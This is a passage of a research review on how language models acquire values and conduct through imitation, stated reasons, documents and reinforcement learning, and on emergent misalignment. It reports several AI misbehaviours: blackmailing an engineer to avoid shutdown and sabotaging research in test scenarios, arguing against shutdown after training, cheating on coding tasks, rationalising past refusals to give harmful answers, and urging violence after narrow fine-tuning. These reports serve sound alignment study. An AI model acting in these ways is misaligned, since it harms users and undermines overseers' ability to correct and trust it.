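Li and colleagues also tested whether models were just imitating. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the rule, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six rules but did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queuing and giving way to each other. Preschoolers who over-imitate often copy irrelevant actions they see an adult perform,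 whereas this model mostly ignored them. The researchers tested only one model on eight rules, so other models might be easier to mislead.

Further training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its success from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

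NormGym tests something closer to manners than to morality, because an agent could learn a convention such as leaving by the left door without learning to help someone who has fallen in front of it.

### Role models in a simulated tribe

In *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of a moral role model in a group of only language-model agents. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played seven members of a tribe in a valley with little food. Instructions made some members selfish and others caring towards their family, their allies or everyone. Each day they could gather food, share it, form alliances, strip the valley of resources or rob each other. They then read a report of the day's events, including the actions of Elder Yuri, a respected and cooperative leader.

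At the end of each day, the agents updated how much they valued four kinds of action, which gave each of them a moral score:

*S* = *V*(alliance) + *V*(sharing) − *V*(exploiting) − *V*(robbing)

The score runs from −4 to 4. Over 30 days with Yuri, the selfish agents' average rose from −0.16 to 0.88, almost the same as the others' final average of 0.90. Yet the selfish agents hardly ever shared food, and they kept exploiting the valley more than the others did. What they wrote about their values had changed more than their conduct had.

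Some apparently better conduct also had a selfish explanation. One selfish agent praised Yuri's alliances because they suited its own aim of gaining resources. In a version where Yuri's cooperation always failed, the selfish agents' average barely changed, from −0.65 to −0.60. This suggests they were copying what worked. The example of Ana's biscuits shows why an observer could easily mistake this for generosity.

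In another version, Yuri turned to robbery on the fifteenth day. Everyone's score dropped, but the agents who had started out caring about others recovered. The selfish agents lost the values they had picked up from Yuri, and their average score stayed below zero for most of the remaining time.

This is weak evidence about people. The same language model played every member of the tribe, and its training text is full of stories about wise elders. The instructions described robbing and exploiting as "morally questionable." Each condition had only three runs.

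Liao and colleagues tried to check their results against a survey of 215 people about life in the valley. People chose to cooperate 62% of the time in the stories with Yuri and 36% of the time in those without a leader. But the two sets of stories also had different characters, problems and options, so Yuri may not explain the difference. The participants also only said what they would do, with no real food at stake.

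### Moral exemplars and explicit rules

If a learner takes on the values of whoever it watches, having it watch better people is an obvious remedy. In *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), Nicolas Berberich and Klaus Diepold proposed training machines to imitate moral exemplars, people whose character others admire. They took the idea from Aristotle's ethics, in which people acquire virtues through experience and practice.

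A simulation by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues offers some support for this. When they added an exemplar who cared about everyone to a society that cared mainly about family and group, people's values broadened within a generation. The change was larger when the exemplar influenced 75% of people rather than 25%. The change lasted, but it grew only if the exemplar continued to influence later generations, as a saint does through stories. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a charismatic dictator could narrow people's values in the same way.

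Someone therefore has to choose the exemplars, and needs an idea of good conduct to choose well. The learner also has to work out why the exemplar acted. A person who gives away their savings may do it out of compassion, for fame, or because they expect a reward in heaven, and a machine that infers the wrong motive will behave differently when nobody is watching.

Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz objected more broadly in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017) that inverse reinforcement learning isn't enough to make a machine ethical, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal the norms behind it. One reason is that norms also concern what people would do in situations that never arise. For example, a shop assistant who has never stolen may be honest, or may never have been alone with the till.

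Norms also depend on the past. Handing someone £10 might be a gift or the repayment of a debt, and a reward function that scores only the present situation can't distinguish the two. In the cooking experiment, participants shared more after receiving help, but the 18 numbers that described each moment included nothing about earlier rounds, so no reward function built on them could represent returning a favour. Engineers can add a record of the past, but they have to know which parts of it matter.

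Arnold and colleagues preferred a hybrid system that learns some things from experience but represents norms as explicit rules, which it can reason about and use to justify its actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz later developed ways to infer such rules from behaviour, using a logic that can express ideas like "always" and "until."

Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), takes a similar approach. Alcaraz objects that training on data or by trial and error does not guarantee what a system has learned, and proposes an agent that learns by reward under the supervision of software advisers. These advisers represent different people's interests and argue about whether a norm applies. One of the thesis's algorithms extracts the reasons behind the advisers' decisions, so that engineers don't have to write them all by hand. Explicit norms also create a problem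 that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the rules. For example, a car that is allowed to speed only in an emergency might learn to cause emergencies so that it can speed.

Inferring rules instead of rewards doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because many rules fit the same behaviour. The models in NormGym wrote their guesses as explicit rules, and 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final answers had no basis in the real one. In one case it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and areas to avoid, neither of which existed. A person who knew the café could still read that answer and cross out the mistakes, which would be much harder with a reward function stored in a neural network's weights.

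## Experiments comparing demonstrations, reasons and rewards in language models

The agents in the cooking game and the café had to work out values and rules from what others did. A language model can also learn from text that states a rule or argues for it. Developers can train copies of one model on texts that differ in only a few respects, so they can separate the effects of examples and explanations more cleanly than psychologists can with children.

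### Refusing a temptation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email reads that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him. Two other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of test runs, averaged over the three scenarios.

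The researchers think Claude's training in good conduct failed to transfer because nearly all of it had consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the tests the model worked alone with software tools. They think it fell back on its pretraining and continued the scenario like a story in which an AI turns on people. In the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct seems to have depended on the name.

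The researchers first tried plain demonstrations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these reduced its misalignment rate only to 15%, although every demonstration showed the right action in nearly the same situation as the test. Because the demonstrations came from Claude itself, Sonnet 4 was probably already likely to give many of these responses, and reproducing those would teach it little.

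The researchers then gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote the responses, which they removed before training. The most effective version told Claude to admit uncertainty about the right course, act openly, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The resulting responses discussed Claude's obligations at more length. Training on them reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. The results were similar when every dataset contained 8,000 responses, so the number of demonstrations doesn't explain the difference.

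Two sample responses illustrate the difference the extra instruction made. In the one written without it, a model that inspects boats for damage has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It writes mostly about its goals, then declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the one written with the instruction, a model has a chance to alter performance data. It notes that this would falsify records, agrees that the performance measure is unfair, and decides to raise the problem through proper channels. The first response also gives a reason for refusing, so the experiment compared brief moral reasoning with a fuller version.

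### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests reduced blackmail and sabotage in those tests, but it didn't improve the model's results on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be allowed to affect without human approval. An automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, but recent attacks have moved faster than staff could respond. Claude declines to pick a number because it thinks the operators, executives and perhaps regulators should decide. It suggests ways to make human approval faster, such as agreeing in advance on responses to known kinds of attack.

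Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of refusals with fuller reasoning. The model trained on advice also scored best overall for misbehaviour on the separate audit. Its training transferred substantially from advising users to acting alone when the model itself is under threat.

| What Sonnet 4 learned to reproduce | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 22% |
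| Refusals of a temptation | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The last row comes from a test of the steps the researchers used to produce the advice. Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, and answered it with a relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Skipping the revision of the question made little difference, but skipping the rewrite of the answer raised the rate of misbehaviour to 19%. The original answers barely helped, while the rewritten ones almost eliminated the misbehaviour. The rewrite could change both the recommendation and the reasons for it, so this result can't show which mattered.

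*Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes another group's training on direct examples, which were failed and successful attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. This training also generalized poorly when the attempts were of a new kind, so the researchers switched to a version of Kutasov and colleagues' method, with about 18,000 documents showing ethical behaviour in varied situations.

The dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* are artificial, and Claude wrote most of the training material. The models tested were pretrained before Anthropic reported on the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of the test. This doesn't show how they would behave if the situation were real. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that a model might still act harmfully in other situations.

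### Reasons as part of the demonstration

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating good behaviour is insufficient and that a model must learn why the behaviour makes sense. Every dataset in the table still trained Sonnet 4 by imitation. The responses it learned to reproduce contained the reasons as well as the decision, and the reasons were in the visible answer, not in private reasoning beforehand. The study therefore shows that some demonstrations teach much more than others. It isn't evidence against imitation, because it doesn't compare imitation with another way of learning.

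It also differs from the experiments in which adults explained to children why they should share. Those children could listen to a reason without repeating it, whereas Sonnet 4 learned to produce the reasons itself, like a girl who practises saying "He has had nothing to eat" each time she gives a coin.

Training a model to state a principle could help because a model that has just written a principle tends to keep what it writes next consistent with it. For example, in a small experiment from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on maths problems whose final answers appeared in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When every training response also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. It stayed about as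 high when the training gave no credit for reproducing the boxed answer, so learning to state the policy was enough.

However, a neutral sentence that has nothing to do with boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," raised the figure to 62.5%, which is more than 60% of the improvement. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this, and other filler sentences had smaller effects. *Teaching Claude Why* has no comparable control, such as equally long responses with irrelevant reflections, so part of its improvement might also come from something other than the content of the reasons. The sentence about boxes is also closer to a rule than a reason, since it gives no reason to box an answer.

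Reasons can make bad conduct transfer too. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models to argue against being shut down, and the model whose training responses gave the fullest reasons for its own survival showed the most self-preservation in new scenarios. In one scenario, where the model was a university's help-desk assistant, the user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running.

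A model may also learn to talk well about ethics without any deeper change. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that standard training rewards answers that invoke human rights and universal principles, so models learn to use this language whether or not they have adopted the principles. Piaget's followers raised a similar objection when children changed their moral verdicts after hearing an adult's. The results with advice partly answer this objection, because Sonnet 4 stopped blackmailing people after it learned to advise users, and that change required more than the right vocabulary.

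The kind of ethics in the training material also affects which views models agree with, which suggests that they learn more than how to sound good. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on four ethical outlooks. Models trained on an ethics of duty agreed more with a duty-based character and less with a utilitarian one, who judges actions by their consequences. These tests measured only agreement with the characters' views, which is weaker evidence than how the models act.

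### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic document training. Claude wrote documents about its constitution, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and the researchers trained a model on these before fine-tuning it on ordinary conversations. They also added stories about AIs that behave well. With enough documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. We can't compare this drop directly with the results for advice, because the 65% comes from one scenario and a model with much less training in good conduct.

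Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail. They showed the AI character setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm, along with the thinking behind its actions. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers are unsure exactly why the stories worked. They believe that the focus on psychological health was important, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

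Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, whereas a conversation in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

The researchers also found that models that remembered more of the constitution behaved better, but larger sets of documents could have improved memory and conduct separately. The models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This suggests that they had partly learned about Claude as a character without identifying with it.

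### Documents that settle what an example means

Several goals can fit the same choices, as in the example of Ana's biscuits. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents can determine which goal a language model learns from an ambiguous example. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents about its "model spec", a description of how it should behave.

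Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small model on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before this, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly, so the example conversations contributed too.

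Li and colleagues then tried the method on scenarios in which a model working as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced and could protect itself by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. Their documents explained why fear of shutdown can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were short and simple, and did not include the tools or long correspondence used in the tests. The table gives misalignment rates for two models.

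| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone worked much worse than training on both the documents and the example conversations. The documents apparently gave the model a way to interpret the examples, and the examples taught it to act on that interpretation. The girl outside the shop would be in a similar position if she had heard a lot about hunger and fairness before seeing her father give the coin.

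The advantage of training on documents first may shrink as the number of examples grows. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With documents first, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations to do equally well, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. For Qwen3-32B, training on enough conversations with written reasoning eventually worked about as well as the combined method. Both approached zero misalignment, so this test can't show whether one is still better. Documents may give a lasting advantage on harder tests, or they may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

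The researchers also compared rules with explained values by writing three model specs around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third was as long as the second but gave more detailed rules instead. Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the bare rules.

Explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explained values. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-32B were 6%, 2% and 0%. These results support Anthropic's decision to explain its reasoning, but they also show that a long list of rules works better than critics of such lists might expect.

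### When documents don't carry over

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from researchers working with it, so a result from another laboratory is particularly useful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported mostly negative findings. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose good actions. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs choose bad actions, and a third on neither set. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had reported lasting benefits from text about well-behaved AIs. The researchers then trained all three copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

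On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one that had read about good AIs first. On more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read documents scored about the same on most tests, and at least as well as the copy that had read none. On tasks that required tools, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. Reading about bad AIs led to better conduct on some tests. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make a model more alert to these issues, whatever the AI in them does.

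These findings don't directly contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs choosing between two actions, while Anthropic's also discussed principles that Claude specifically should follow. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its model had no training examples of good conduct in conversation. Li and colleagues likewise found that documents had little effect without such examples. But OpenAI's documents did mention why the AI avoided the alternative, so including a reason isn't enough to make conduct transfer.

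### Conduct after further training

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good conduct lasts through reinforcement learning, using four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning beforehand. The other three were also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those were then trained on demonstrations of good conduct or conversations about the model's values. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that the versions that behaved better before reinforcement learning still behaved better afterwards, both in avoiding misconduct and in showing admirable conduct.

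This was an easy test because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier training had also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

Further training can undo good conduct even when the training material is harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' models and trained them further on ordinary questions unrelated to ethics. The model previously trained only on conversations lost up to 88% of its improvement in conduct, while the one trained on documents first lost up to 39%. Both became better at answering science questions, so a developer who checked only their skills would have seen progress. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

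Conduct survives less well when rewards directly oppose it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used documents, conversations and rewards to train a small OpenAI model on a constitution with five rules. They then rewarded it for breaking the rules, in one experiment by answering harmful requests that arrived in a particular disguise. After 60 steps of this training, an ordinary copy of the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. Copies trained on the constitution reached 60% in that time and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers also kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on other requests, the figure still rose to 65%.

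The rule against causing harm may not have caused the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule learned the bad behaviour about equally slowly. The constitution-trained copies had learned to reason about their rules, and they used that reasoning to excuse breaking them. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the ordinary copy.

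A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The ordinary copy's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained copies also learned to cheat. They still cheated less than the ordinary copy on short writing tasks, so some of the earlier training lasted, mainly on tasks unlike those where cheating had been rewarded.

Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, and found little difference. The reasons were strange, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results. In one constitution, the reason to avoid harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The experiment therefore shows that adding just any justification isn't enough, but it doesn't test whether concern for the people a model might hurt would work better.

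Training on documents can also fail to limit the damage once a model has learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good conduct, in an unsuccessful attempt to stop cheating from making the model worse in other ways.

### Does fine-tuning only memorize?

Many researchers believe that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to repeat its examples, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) teaches skills it can use elsewhere. Chu and colleagues popularized this view in 2025 with the phrase "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes." If this view is right, examples would be a poor way to teach conduct that has to transfer to new situations. However, several later papers trace much of the difference between the two methods to the training data.

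Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the original finding with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned from demonstrations that used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the instructions changed the commands to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the models' success rate fell almost to zero.

The researchers then made a version of the game that asked for numbers but accepted only the old words. The models did nearly as well as in training. They could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instructions, because these had never changed during training. When the researchers used different command words in each demonstration, the models learned to follow the instructions. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations helped with larger and harder puzzles. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or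 beat reinforcement learning in these games.

The amount of data also affects how well fine-tuning generalizes. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. In the usual comparison, a model makes eight attempts at each problem in reinforcement learning but copies only one correct solution in fine-tuning. When fine-tuning used as many solutions as reinforcement learning used attempts, including wrong solutions, it generalized about as well. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model.

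Imitation can pass on a skill that generalizes, but a person or model has to find the solutions first. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, too, the step-by-step reasoning came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. These studies show that a learner can copy what another model discovered through reward, but not that demonstrations can replace that discovery.

Training length and model capability also affect the result. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 20,000 worked solutions to maths problems. After one pass through the data, a model with 14 billion parameters had improved in mathematics but only a little in other subjects, and it had got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44% to 63% on a science test and from 38% to 55% on a programming test. Researchers who stopped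 early would have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't generalize. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse. It copied the length of the solutions without becoming much better at reasoning, much like a learner who copies a demonstrator's movements but misses their purpose.

Almost all these tests measure skill, but Ren and colleagues also measured one aspect of conduct. After training on the same maths solutions, the models answered many more harmful requests. The 14-billion-parameter model talked itself into helping in 6% of responses before training and 67% after, for example by deciding that the request was for educational purposes. When the training solutions left out the exploratory reasoning, the figure was 31%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models learned the useful habit of persisting until they find a way round an obstacle, and then treated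 their own refusal as the obstacle.

### Why imitation can cause forgetting

Training a model on a new task can also damage its existing abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions, software tool use and a robot task. Both methods could teach the new task, but fine-tuning made models forget much more of what they could do before.

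The researchers found that they could predict forgetting from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single question is

*D* = Σ π₀(*y*) log(π₀(*y*) / π(*y*)), summed over all answers *y*

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability the model gave to answer *y* before training, and π(*y*) is its probability after training. Suppose a model must add 2 and 2 and can write the answer as a digit or a word. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

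| Model | "4" | "four" | Wrong answers | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| After rewards for correct answers | 66% | 33% | 1% | 0.14 |
| After copying a teacher who writes "four" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.33 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the one fine-tuned on demonstrations has moved about 16 times as far from the original model as the one trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Fine-tuning makes the model match the demonstrator, however different the two were at the start.

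Imitation can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues showed this in a simple image-recognition task by calculating which correct answers were closest to the model's existing ones and using those as demonstrations. Developers usually can't calculate such ideal demonstrations in practice, but they can choose a demonstrator that resembles the learner. Claude's rewritten advice may have had this advantage, since Sonnet 4 was learning from edited answers from a Claude model.

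In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved that copying a teacher's style alone can cause forgetting, even if every demonstration is correct. Their proof concerns a very simple model that sorts inputs into two classes and has several ways to express each answer. Under certain conditions, learning the teacher's preferred expressions shifts the boundary between the classes, so the model starts to make mistakes on a task it had mastered. Rewards for correctness alone don't have this effect, because they treat all correct expressions equally.

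When the aim is to teach good conduct, however, style may be part of the lesson. A reward given only for putting the coin in the man's cup would give the girl no reason to crouch. Keeping the trained model close to the starting model protects good conduct only if the starting model already behaved well.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

The comparisons of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning mostly rewarded correct answers. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested rewards for conduct in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model create difficult conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks about a medical study that the assistant cited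 earlier but nobody can find. A good response withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another source.

These conversations made up only 5% of the data in one model's reinforcement learning. A second model received the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and there was a significant decline on 3.

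In a stricter test of transfer, the researchers trained a model only on conversations about health. It still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. The model trained on all the fields was also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with instructions, and its conduct declined less after the researchers fine-tuned it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers.

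Reward can therefore teach conduct that transfers, without any example to copy. But the criteria contained much of the information that a good example would have provided, and the researchers didn't test whether demonstrations of the same responses would have worked as well. Kutasov and colleagues come closer to that comparison. They briefly report that reinforcement learning on their prompts, with rewards for good conduct, had effects similar to those of fine-tuning, but they give no figures.

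## Experiments on bad and unintended lessons in training data

If the girl's father had pocketed a coin the man dropped, instead of giving him one, she might have learned to pick up dropped coins. She might also have decided that her father takes whatever he can get, and started cheating at school to be like him. Language models can learn from bad examples in this broader way, even when they all come from one narrow task.

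### From insecure code to harmful answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, then asked it about other subjects. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to bad conduct on unrelated questions.

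The model misbehaved only some of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had picked out and 6% of answers to a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because it doesn't depend on that selection.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user wanted it for a security course. This largely removed the bad conduct on other subjects. The model had still learned to produce insecure code, so the code alone can't explain the wider harm. An assistant is being helpful when it gives a security class the flawed code it asked for, but not when it gives the same code to an unsuspecting programmer.

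Bad advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad answers made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers to the same questions did not. The model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad answers, the effect appeared once 25% of the health answers were bad, but for code, 75% had to be bad.

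A model can develop this problem without training on bad examples. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model for giving bad advice, and it too became broadly misaligned. They suggest that the training drew on something already in the model, because a reward contains far less information than a written answer.

These models clearly behaved badly in ways the examples did not show, but it is much less certain that the children who watched the attack on the Bobo doll did so.

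### A character from pretraining

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the characters, learned in pretraining, that would be likely to write it. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model's conduct gets worse on other subjects too. On this account, the model learns the demonstrator's apparent character as well as the demonstrated behavior.

Marks and colleagues ask, for each training example, what sort of character would give that answer to that request. They apply this question to harmless examples as well. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. The bird names have nothing to do with the number of states, but someone who used them might well have lived at that time.

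An example with invented figures shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose a careful assistant writes insecure code in 1% of its answers and a saboteur does so in 90%, and a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the assistant is careful. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 90, so the probability of a saboteur rises from 0.1% to about 8% after one example and 89% after two. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would supply it about equally often, so the odds stay near 999 to 1. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this exact calculation, but the example shows why changing the request could matter so much.

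Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find those that became more active after training on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity made such answers less frequent. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm, so the character the models imitate may sometimes be closer to someone giving terrible advice as a joke than to a villain.

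Further training should also be able to restore a model's good character after bad examples have strengthened a bad one. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned coding model on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the original bad examples had nothing to do with health.

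In July 2026, Nadaf tested the explanation by trying to remove the bad character. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a *direction* is a pattern of change across that list. Nadaf gave the model Qwen2.5-14B the same answers with two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the speaker as careful. Since only the instruction changed, the differences in activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences followed similar directions in four unrelated fields.

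Nadaf then removed those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% after fine-tuning with the same number of random directions removed. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter in this one model. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show that they are responsible only for its spread. Nadaf extracted them from a model already fine-tuned as an assistant, so it's unclear whether they came from pretraining. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained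 on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

### Is there one bad character?

If fine-tuning gave a model a single bad character, we might expect the model to describe itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad example and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI.

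The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers. The version trained on insecure code picked its own harmful answer as the more likely response only 14% of the time when shown it beside an alternative.

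This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which every kind of bad example produces the same openly wicked character. The models could still have learned a character of some kind, since a swindler would also describe himself as honest. However, Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-description corresponded to nearly unrelated directions in the models' activity. Fine-tuning may therefore change how a model acts without changing much of what it says about itself, so asking a model about its conduct is a poor way to test it.

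Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. That share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, the models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person.

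Some of this damage comes from fine-tuning in general. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code. Their account and the leading explanation could both be true, because a model might shift towards a worse character and also play every character more crudely.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. They found that models with nearly identical overall misalignment rates often misbehaved in very different ways. They also warn that the usual measurements depend heavily on the choice of questions and on which AI model judges the answers. In addition, they warn that researchers have tested rival explanations on such different models and data that nobody can yet choose between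 them.

### Predicting how far bad conduct spreads

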